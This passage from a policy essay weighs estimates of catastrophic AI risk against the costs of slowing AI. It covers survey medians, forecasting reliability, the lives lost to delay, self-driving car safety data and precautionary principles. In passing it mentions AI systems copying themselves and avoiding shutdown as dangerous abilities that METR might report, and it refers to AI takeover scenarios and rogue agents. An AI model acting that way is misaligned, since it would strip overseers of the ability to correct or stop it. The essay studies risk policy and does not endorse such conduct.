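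The mean in that survey is nearly twice the median because a minority of the answers are very high. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile is 1 percent, the 75th is 25 percent, and some answers are as high as 100 percent. Suppose five researchers answer 0.1, 1, 10, 25 and 60 percent. The median is the middle answer, 10 percent, while the mean is about 19 percent, mostly because of the two highest answers. If the highest answer changes from 60 to 90 percent, the mean rises to about 25 percent and the median stays at 10 percent.

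The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is the right value for p in the inequality *p × e × H > C*, but only if you have no idea whom to trust and give everyone equal weight. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, objects that the mean is misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent.

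### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures, partly because a state that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation that does not rely on controversial beliefs reasonable people can reject. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all of them fail here.

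One way to estimate a probability is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for extinction by AI they think there is no useful class at all. We can't infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project supports their view. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. The two groups disagree about which fact is relevant.

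Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen a catastrophic impact, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physics shows roughly what size would be catastrophic. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some people have estimated how much computing power general intelligence needs by assuming it needs as much as a brain, but these estimates don't address loss of control.

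That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. A quarter of the experts still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the graph. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent people warning about AI, partly agrees with the criticism. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that 10 percent within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

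Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record doesn't show that a forecaster can be trusted on very unlikely events. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so she may overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. The usual *logarithmic score* is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the lowest probability she reports is ε, the expected difference between their scores is only about ε². Telling that difference from luck takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, which is a hundred million when ε is 1 percent.

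The number is this large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of which aren't about rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1 percent, roughly a thousand would be enough to detect the exaggeration. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable". But nobody has a thousand questions that resemble extinction by AI, so the lack of a reference class is still a problem.

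They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and logarithmic scoring discourages forecasts of zero because the penalty is infinite if the event happens. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. This could mean that learning about the arguments persuades people, or that people who are already worried are more likely to learn about them.

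Agreement between forecasters is also weak evidence that they are right, since they can share the same mistakes. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The median estimate was 10 percent, and nine in ten estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models learned from text that very probably includes the published surveys, so their answers are closer to a repetition of those surveys than to an independent estimate.

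### How the forecasts have done so far

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, which people can check. Narayanan co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts.

Cautious forecasters have generally predicted AI's abilities less accurately than alarmed ones. In 2016 AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Portfolio reports that the date had moved to 2059 by 2022, to 2047 by 2023 and to 2042 by the end of 2024. A forecast that keeps moving earlier was probably too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially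 underestimating progress. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the technology was much more accurate.

The alarmed forecasters' boldest claims have not yet been settled. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. "After All" suggests that the group had changed its mind at least once. The cautious side's long-range forecasts also remain untested. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects AI that beats nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work to arrive in 2050, if it arrives this century.

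The 2023 project gives a strong reason not to trust the concerned forecasters more about extinction just because they were right about capabilities. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 percent, but their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. They disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond, and someone could forecast every benchmark perfectly while knowing little about these questions.

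One of the best short-term tests the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates by only about one point out of 23. Much of their disagreement is about timing. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of severe harm from AI and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Severe harm here includes extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being.

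Capability forecasts have some use here. The 2026 panel's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high assuming rapid progress, so a sceptic who turns out to have underestimated the speed of progress should become more worried. How much more depends on the other premises, which nobody has a track record of forecasting.

### What a government can do without a number it trusts

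Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should arguably also work if the risk turns out to be high.

A government also can't avoid acting on a probability. If it rejects a restriction because of the cost, it acts as though p is below *C/(e × H)*, even if no one writes that down. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom. That principle is reasonable, but it is about coercion and doesn't make the risk smaller. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities let people check later who was right about AI progress.

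A doctoral researcher writing in Marcus's newsletter makes the more practical suggestion of first working out what probability would change a particular decision. A rough range may then be enough. Suppose a government is considering a one-year slowdown that would remove a tenth of the danger, and that a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive today. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the slowdown, and only people alive today are counted, the expected number of lives saved is p × 0.1 × 8 billion. The harm from delay is also measured in lives.

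| Estimate of p | Expected lives saved | Worth it if delay costs 50,000 lives? | If it costs 1 million? | If it costs 20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 1% | 8 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10% | 80 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If delay costs 50,000 lives, all three people should support the slowdown, and they can stop arguing about p. If it costs a million, the break-even probability is 0.125 percent. The person who says 1 percent and the person who says 10 percent agree, and only the person who says 0.01 percent objects. At 20 million, the disagreement between 1 and 10 percent decides the matter. (Formal models, including Bostrom's and those of economists, derive tolerable levels of risk in more detail.)

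One of the sceptics in the 2023 project said there should be no difference in policy between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying. That is right for a policy that does little harm, but not for every policy. It also matters how well the policy works. If the slowdown would remove only a thousandth of the danger, even someone who sees a 10 percent chance that everyone will die should expect it to save 800,000 lives, and should reject it if it would cause a million deaths.

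If the example included everyone who might ever live, H could be so large that almost any p would justify almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Their warning is strongest in this case, because the calculation depends on tiny probabilities, which people are worst at estimating.

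AI researchers who give these estimates don't agree on one policy. In the survey with a median of 10 percent, 34 percent were most optimistic about a faster global pace of development, 29 percent about the current pace and 34 percent about a slower one. In a different survey, reported by November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The events of the summer may have changed some minds, but a different sample or wording could also explain the difference.

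The inequality requires the probability of catastrophe if the government does *not* adopt the policy, but most forecasters estimate the probability given what they expect governments to do. A forecast can therefore be low partly because it assumes that governments will restrict AI, which makes it a poor argument against restricting it. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some of the panel also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could happen.

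## What is lost when useful AI arrives later

A slowdown that removed a tenth of the danger would be well worth it if 50,000 people died because of the delay, but much less obviously so if 20 million did. To tell which figure is closer, we need to know what people lose when useful AI arrives later.

The most serious loss is death. Someone who dies of cancer in 2034 gets nothing from a cure that arrives in 2035, however fast medicine advances afterwards. Years spent ill can't be recovered either.

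A delay only postpones some income. If a factory that AI makes possible opens a year late and then runs for its full thirty years, its owners earn the same money a year later and lose only the use of it for that year.

Other income is lost for good. Suppose AI would raise a nurse's pay by $2,000 a year from 2030, and a slowdown delays the raise to 2031. She never gets the first $2,000, because she won't work an extra year to make up for it. Whole economies can lose income this way. If an economy grows at 3 percent a year and a slowdown puts it a year behind, it will be about 3 percent smaller than it would have been until it catches up.

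The *cost of delay* is what people lose permanently when useful AI arrives later. It includes the deaths, the years of illness and the nurse's $2,000, but not the factory's earnings, which are only postponed. The argument that the world can make up a lost year therefore doesn't apply to the cancer patient.

### From deaths per day to the cost of a slowdown

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses this figure to argue that going without superintelligence is dangerous too. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and he models life expectancy to work out when to develop superintelligence.

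But 170,000 is the total number of people who die each day, not the number who would die because of a day's slowdown. To estimate the second number, you need to know what share of deaths more advanced AI would prevent, how soon it would do so, and how far the slowdown would postpone this. Nobody has measured any of these, so the table uses two sets of assumptions that are deliberately far apart.

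| Step | Low assumptions | High assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year worldwide | 62 million | 62 million |
| Share that more advanced AI would prevent | 1% | 50% |
| When it would reach that share without a slowdown | In 30 years | In 10 years |
| How far a one-year slowdown would postpone this | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| **Extra deaths** | **About 60,000** | **About 31 million** |

If a treatment would prevent 1,000 deaths a year whenever it arrived, a year's delay would mean 1,000 more deaths, whether the treatment was due in 2030 or 2045. But a loss decades ahead is easier to avoid, because people have time to make up the delay, for instance by approving drugs faster.

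The high total is about 500 times the low one. If the slowdown removes a tenth of the danger and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the slowdown is worthwhile when p is above 0.01 percent under the low assumptions, or above about 4 percent under the high ones. At a p of 10 percent, it is worthwhile under both sets of assumptions, but at 1 percent, only under the low ones.

Counting deaths also ignores people's ages. Many of those who die each day are old, and a cure for one disease might give them only a few more years before another killed them. To prevent half of all deaths, AI would probably have to produce a treatment for ageing itself, which Bostrom thinks superintelligence could do. Each death would then mean far more lost years of life than it does now, but so would each death in a catastrophe.

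### The strongest claims, and what limits them

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that the preventable ones would be "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that AI can save lives "if we let it", and that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. A response in Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and pointed to the lives that AI might end.

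"Murder" is the wrong word because people who want to slow AI down don't intend the deaths, though the deaths would still be real. The word "any" is a bigger problem, since a slowdown causes deaths only if it delays something that would have prevented them.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". If he is right, a one-year delay during that period would hold up roughly a decade of ordinary medical progress. He expected experiments, clinical trials and regulation to slow things down, which is partly why he predicted years rather than weeks.

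The drug rentosertib shows what he had in mind. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico says it took about 18 months to find a candidate. People first took the drug in late 2021, but *Nature Medicine* did not publish the results of a mid-stage trial until June 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients taking 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts for years.

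If a slowdown delays a drug's design by a year, the drug enters trials and reaches patients a year late, however long the trials take. The loss is smaller only if hospitals and regulators already have a backlog and could not have tested the drug any sooner.

The best evidence of such a queue comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools increased lines of code about 17-fold and commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent, but the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50 percent and finished releases by only 30 percent.

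The likely reason is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work at the next stage, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with a single stage, where A is what AI produces, H is human work and the two matter equally, output is

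Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. If A and H both start at 1, so does Y. If A grows without limit while H stays at 1, Y rises only to about 1.26, which means that even an endless supply of free code would give people only about a quarter more finished software.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, so it may miss some of the benefit. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) shows a similar gap. AI writes an estimated 29 percent of US functions in the programming language Python but raises code contributions by only 3.6 percent.

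Generative AI has advanced furthest in software, and firms in other fields have seen less progress. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours. This suggests that people can use a tool widely before it changes how much they earn or work. It is no longer good evidence of what AI can do, because the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than the agents of 2026.

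In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (Persuasion, October 2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama responds to talk of 10 to 20 percent annual growth. He doubts that a shortage of intelligence is what holds back the economy. (An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation defines "explosive" growth as at least 30 percent a year, a rate that would double the world economy every two to three years.) Fukuyama thinks the planet would run short of land, water and energy, that inventors will always need to build things and watch them fail, and that politics also limits growth. An engineer at an AI company had told an audience that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama answers that engineers already know how to build water systems, and that the obstacles are residents who don't want to pay more, workers who fear for their jobs and, in some places, armed gangs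 that sell water.

The water example is convincing, but his other two points are weaker. He says no amount of superintelligence could simulate how material objects behave, yet he cites AlphaFold as an achievement, and that AI system predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists used to have to work out by experiment. And an economy can grow without using more land or water, since a better medicine may need no more of either than the one it replaces. Fukuyama still expects huge gains in productivity. If he is right about the obstacles, slowing frontier AI would sacrifice less than Andreessen thinks, because the benefits of cleverer AI would often be delayed anyway until pipes and factories were built and votes were won.

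### The case of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-measured example of what is lost by waiting for safer AI. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND, compared allowing the cars in the United States once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Across hundreds of possible futures, waiting never saved more lives in the long run, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

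Driverless cars now seem about as safe as the cautious policy required, at least in preventing injuries. Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent, published figures in September 2026 for 270 million miles of driving in five American cities. It estimates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

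Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but independent researchers have found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million of those miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, counting crashes serious enough that a driver would normally tell the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, crashes with injuries were 81 percent less common, which is almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

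The same study found large differences between cities. The crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample there was small. The researchers also had to judge which incidents a person would have reported, and they counted only 22 percent of the 736 crashes that companies had reported. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to publish how far their cars drive without a human.

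Insurance claims suggest that Waymo's better safety record owes little to its cars being newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

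There is less evidence about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's 270 million miles. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

The benefit so far is also small, because Waymo has so few cars. Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days when they were driving about 4 million miles a week. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so all the miles in Waymo's record equal about 45 minutes of the country's driving.

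This is good evidence that delaying a safe technology leads to more deaths, but moving too fast can also cause delay. In October 2023 a car belonging to Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked down. California suspended Cruise's permit, and the next year General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its driverless taxis.

RAND's argument also depends on people being able to correct early mistakes, which they can do with a badly designed car but not after an AI catastrophe.

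### Slowing the frontier without slowing use

If frontier AI training paused, Waymo's cars could keep driving, hospitals could keep using the models they already have, and Insilico could finish its trials. Much of what people could gain from AI in the next few years depends on using existing models better, and Demirer's results suggest that people are far from using them as well as they could.

Some people who fear overreaction worry mainly about losing these nearer benefits. A writer in The Fulcrum who used to put catastrophic risks first says he now worries most that people will miss out on benefits that are "already feasible". Slowing only frontier AI development would leave these benefits mostly intact. Rules on how doctors, drivers or teachers may use AI would threaten them more, but such rules have little to do with warnings of extinction.

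Still, the gains from everyday use depend partly on new models. In Demirer's study, productivity gains followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that better models help people who already have an AI tool. A future model might also write code that needs less review, which would shorten the queue. Fewer new models would then mean smaller gains, even if nobody restricted use.

The type of slowdown also matters. Safety tests on new models would not affect existing ones, but a limit on the supply of advanced chips could affect both, because companies use the same chips to train models and to run them. A slowdown might also affect existing models by reducing investment. A reader of the newsletter Slow Boring asked whether a slowdown would burst an AI investment bubble and damage the whole economy. If investors did pull out, companies might build fewer of the data centres that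 run existing models.

So this objection to the high estimate is strong for benefits that today's AI could deliver, where an assumption like the table's five-week delay is most plausible. It is much weaker for Amodei's compressed century or Bostrom's cure for ageing. Both require AI far beyond the present frontier, so delaying the frontier by a year could easily delay treatment for patients by a year.

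### Which route to advanced AI

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, thinks people often fail to compare the current route to advanced AI with other routes. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she describes people who see a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 30 percent chance of utopia and conclude that AI is worth the risk. She compares this to driving to a new job at 200 miles an hour because there is only a 10 percent chance of dying on the way and a 30 percent chance that the job will transform your life. The driver should compare driving at 200 with driving at a normal speed. She also thinks people should say which route their p(doom) refers to.

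Grace is right about the comparison, and it greatly reduces the loss that Andreessen and others can blame on caution. If a slower route also leads to the cures, caution makes people wait longer for them but doesn't forfeit their whole value, though the extra wait can still do great harm.

Suppose a fast route has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise brings AI in 2030 that prevents half of all deaths. A slower route has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise brings the same AI in 2033. About 84 million people would die because of the three-year delay, after allowing for the chance that the fast route kills everyone. The lower risk would save 400 million lives in expectation, so the slower route is clearly better. But if the slower route reduced the risk by only one percentage point, it would save 80 million, and the two routes would be about equal.

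One reader told Grace that no available option was comparable to driving at a normal speed. He thought that unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk, but that trying to pause would make a less responsible organisation more likely to build superintelligence first. If that is true of a particular pause, it would delay the benefits of AI and also make people less safe.

Some proposed slow routes to advanced AI are not slow by ordinary standards. "Plan A", from the follow-up to *AI 2027*, is an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, presenting it for the 80,000 Hours podcast, say that the economy would still roughly double every year. The newsletter *Faster, Please!*, which is generally enthusiastic about growth, dismisses the plan's economics as absurd in *Week In Review #41*. But even if growth were a small fraction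 of that rate, people would not be giving up the benefits of AI under the plan.

### Large benefits and large dangers

The highest estimates of what delay would lose us and the highest estimates of the danger both depend on AI soon becoming extremely powerful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the same burst of progress will bring much longer healthy lives and enormous wealth, along with new weapons and the risk of an AI takeover. In the *AI 2027* ending that Pinker criticises, AI cures most diseases and ends poverty before it kills everyone. That is only a story, but it illustrates that years of great benefits would not prove a system safe.

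It is therefore hard to believe both that AI will defeat ageing within a decade and that it could not possibly be dangerous. Anyone who uses the 31 million figure should also use a p that fits AI powerful enough to prevent half of all deaths, which will probably be higher than their p for a modest improvement on today's models. A low p is reasonable for someone who thinks AI will remain a useful but limited tool, but they should then use a figure closer to 60,000.

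The two don't always have to rise together. AlphaFold is very useful to biologists and has no obvious way to take over the world, and similar specialised systems might bring large medical gains without superintelligence. Better safety research could also lower p for a given level of power.

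## Precaution, and the argument that reacting too little is worse

Many people who fear under-reaction accept that delaying AI would cost lives. They still think the two errors aren't comparable, because humanity can recover from one and not from the other. In steps, this *asymmetry argument* goes as follows:

1. AI catastrophe is a realistic possibility.
2. If it happens, nobody can undo it.
3. If a slowdown turns out to be unnecessary, people can end it and get most of the benefits later.
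4. There may be no second attempt, because the first serious failure could be the fatal one.
5. So when the evidence is unclear, restricting AI too much is the better mistake.

The second premise is true by definition. The third is true of humanity but not of the cancer patient who dies before the cure arrives. The comparison is therefore between a large but limited loss of life and the loss of everyone, or of everyone's control over the future. The fourth premise is uncertain. The break-in at Hugging Face was a failure that everybody survived, so at least some warnings come early. Nobody knows whether later failures will be survivable, and a run of small ones could lead people to assume that failures are always small.

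The conclusion also requires a premise missing from the list: that the restriction would make catastrophe less likely. If it would not, people would bear the losses from a slowdown without being any safer.

Some people make the argument without relying on the risk of extinction. According to the column in The Irish Times, slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain, and a takeover of large parts of the internet by rogue agents would be bad enough. This version is easier to believe, but it loses some of the asymmetry between reacting too little and reacting too much, because people could eventually rebuild the internet.

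### Ten million years for one percentage point

The asymmetry is greatest on the *impersonal view*, which counts the lives of people whose existence depends on our choice as well as those of people who will exist anyway. Bostrom (2003) worked out what follows from that view in "Astronomical Waste", where he at first seems to argue for haste.

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Each second of delay in settling those stars would then lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. With simulated minds in place of biological people, Bostrom's figure is about 10²⁹ a second. By this reasoning, nothing seems to matter more than speeding up technology.

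Bostrom then points out that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. Suppose the settled future would last T years and be equally good in each of them. A delay of d years loses the fraction d/T of its value. If survival is otherwise likely, one percentage point less existential risk saves about a hundredth of its value. The two are equal when

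d = 0.01 × T

If T is a billion years, d is 10 million years. This is the basis for Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should make reducing existential risk their top priority by a wide margin.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on the future being long and on later years counting as much as earlier ones. The exact population doesn't matter because it cancels out. He says the conclusion holds under some discounting of the future, but it can't hold under much discounting at a steady rate. If each year counts 1 percent less than the one before, the whole future is worth only about 100 times its first year, and cutting risk by one percentage point justifies about a year's delay.

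The result also depends on counting people who might never exist. A *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction would then be terrible because everyone alive would lose an average of perhaps 40 years of life. Bostrom put that in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, which makes it very important but not overriding. He added that if advanced technology might enormously extend the lives of people now alive, they have a strong reason to want it soon, and must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He makes this comparison in his 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence.

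So the famous figure doesn't settle the dispute over delay. Someone who cares about a future of a billion years should accept almost any temporary slowdown that lowers the risk at all, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today has to weigh the deaths a slowdown could cause against the deaths it could prevent.

### Muggers, bans that never end, and other dangers

In the thought experiment known as *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. You don't believe him, but if you give even a tiny probability to his being honest, he can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Something is wrong with this reasoning, since anybody could use it to take anything from you.

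The same trick works with Bostrom's numbers. A population of 10²³ lasting a billion years comes to around 10³⁰ lives. A law that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion would then save a trillion lives in expectation, over a hundred times the number of people now alive. No one can estimate a risk that precisely, and an opponent could claim just as reasonably that the law would raise the risk by the same amount.

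Most people who warn about AI answer that they aren't relying on tiny probabilities. A median estimate of 5 or 10 percent among AI researchers may be badly wrong, but it is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Jeroen Hopster, who writes about decisions under climate uncertainty, says that scholars of precaution all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility before it justifies precaution. That requirement excludes Pascal's mugging, though scholars have no agreed way of telling a realistic possibility from a far-fetched one. The reply also covers only the size of the danger, not how much a policy would reduce it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 10 percent likely, but defends a particular bill because it might lower that figure by a trillionth, is still relying on a tiny probability.

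Bostrom later raised a more awkward objection to his own argument, which is that a slowdown might become a permanent ban. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, an opinion piece hostile to the warnings, quotes an interview in which he said it "would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence". He thought this unlikely, and less likely than disaster from AI itself, but more likely than it used to be. He imagined alarm growing until people said, "let's wait for a thousand years before we do that".

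By his own arithmetic, if cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, a cut of a ten-thousandth of a percentage point would justify a delay of a thousand years. But if people could reach most of what is valuable in the future only with advanced AI, then giving it up for good, or *permanent relinquishment*, would itself be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, because it would be a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pause that cut the risk of AI catastrophe by two percentage points but had a three-point chance of becoming permanent would then do more harm than good, even on the view that seems to favour caution most. People alive today would miss the benefits of advanced AI whether the delay lasted a thousand years or forever.

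This objection weakens the third premise of the asymmetry argument but doesn't reverse it. A later government can repeal a ban, and a ban is permanent only if every capable country maintains it indefinitely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recounts how courts and officials rolled back US export controls on encryption software. But the surveillance powers that developed after terrorists began using dynamite never went away, according to the same essay. The objection is therefore a good reason to give a pause an end date and a test for lifting it, but a weaker reason to reject a pause.

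AI might also protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, which is a reason not to delay it. Pointing to the huge number of future lives at stake doesn't answer this objection, because extinction from any cause would lose the same future. Suppose these other dangers together carry a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and advanced AI would halve it. A ten-year delay would then add about half a percentage point of risk, so it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the danger from AI by more than that. This is a modest requirement if p(doom) is 10 percent, but an impossible one if it is 0.1 percent. The objection also assumes that AI would reduce these other dangers overall, when it might equally help someone design a pandemic.

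### What precautionary principles require

When governments act before they have proof of harm, they usually appeal to a *precautionary principle*, one of a family of rules under which lack of proof is not a reason to delay protection. The idea grew partly out of cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease until it was too late to prevent much of the harm.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares the two best-known versions of the principle. Under the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not put off cost-effective protection just because scientists are not yet certain of the harm. This version is weak because it rules out one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't specify which measures to take, and it lets states reject any that cost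 too much.

The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is much stronger. It says that people should take precautions when an activity threatens harm, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and that those who want to carry on the activity should bear the burden of proof. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that strong versions of the precautionary principle also drop the restriction to serious or irreversible damage.

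For AI, a strong precautionary principle might mean requiring a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a government could introduce this in stages. Companies would first notify it of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before starting, as people already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. By contrast, *Regulating AI* (2026) found that American states' policy reports tend to treat AI as unavoidable and to assume that regulation follows innovation.

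Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle fails because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment. If a company must prove that a new medical AI is safe, a regulator who keeps it from patients should have to prove that withholding it is safe. Neither can prove this, so the principle forbids both releasing the AI and withholding it.

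Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. Losses trouble them more than missed gains, so a death caused by a new drug troubles them more than a death that a new drug would have prevented. They tend to think of nature as benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how unlikely a danger is, and overlook the side effects of regulation. All of this could make people overreact to AI. But worrying about dangers that come easily to mind could just as well make them underreact, because nobody remembers a human extinction. Extinction comes easily to mind only from films, and for many people that is a good reason not to take it seriously.

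### Planning for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend precaution by limiting it. His version relies on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that with option A you will either receive $100 or be shot, with option B you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist, and you have no idea of the odds. Under maximin, you would choose B, as most people would.

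Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. It ranks an option that yields 7 or 6 above one that yields 15 or 5, however unlikely the 5 is. Gardiner therefore applies it only when four conditions hold, most of which he takes from John Rawls: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and the threat is realistic.

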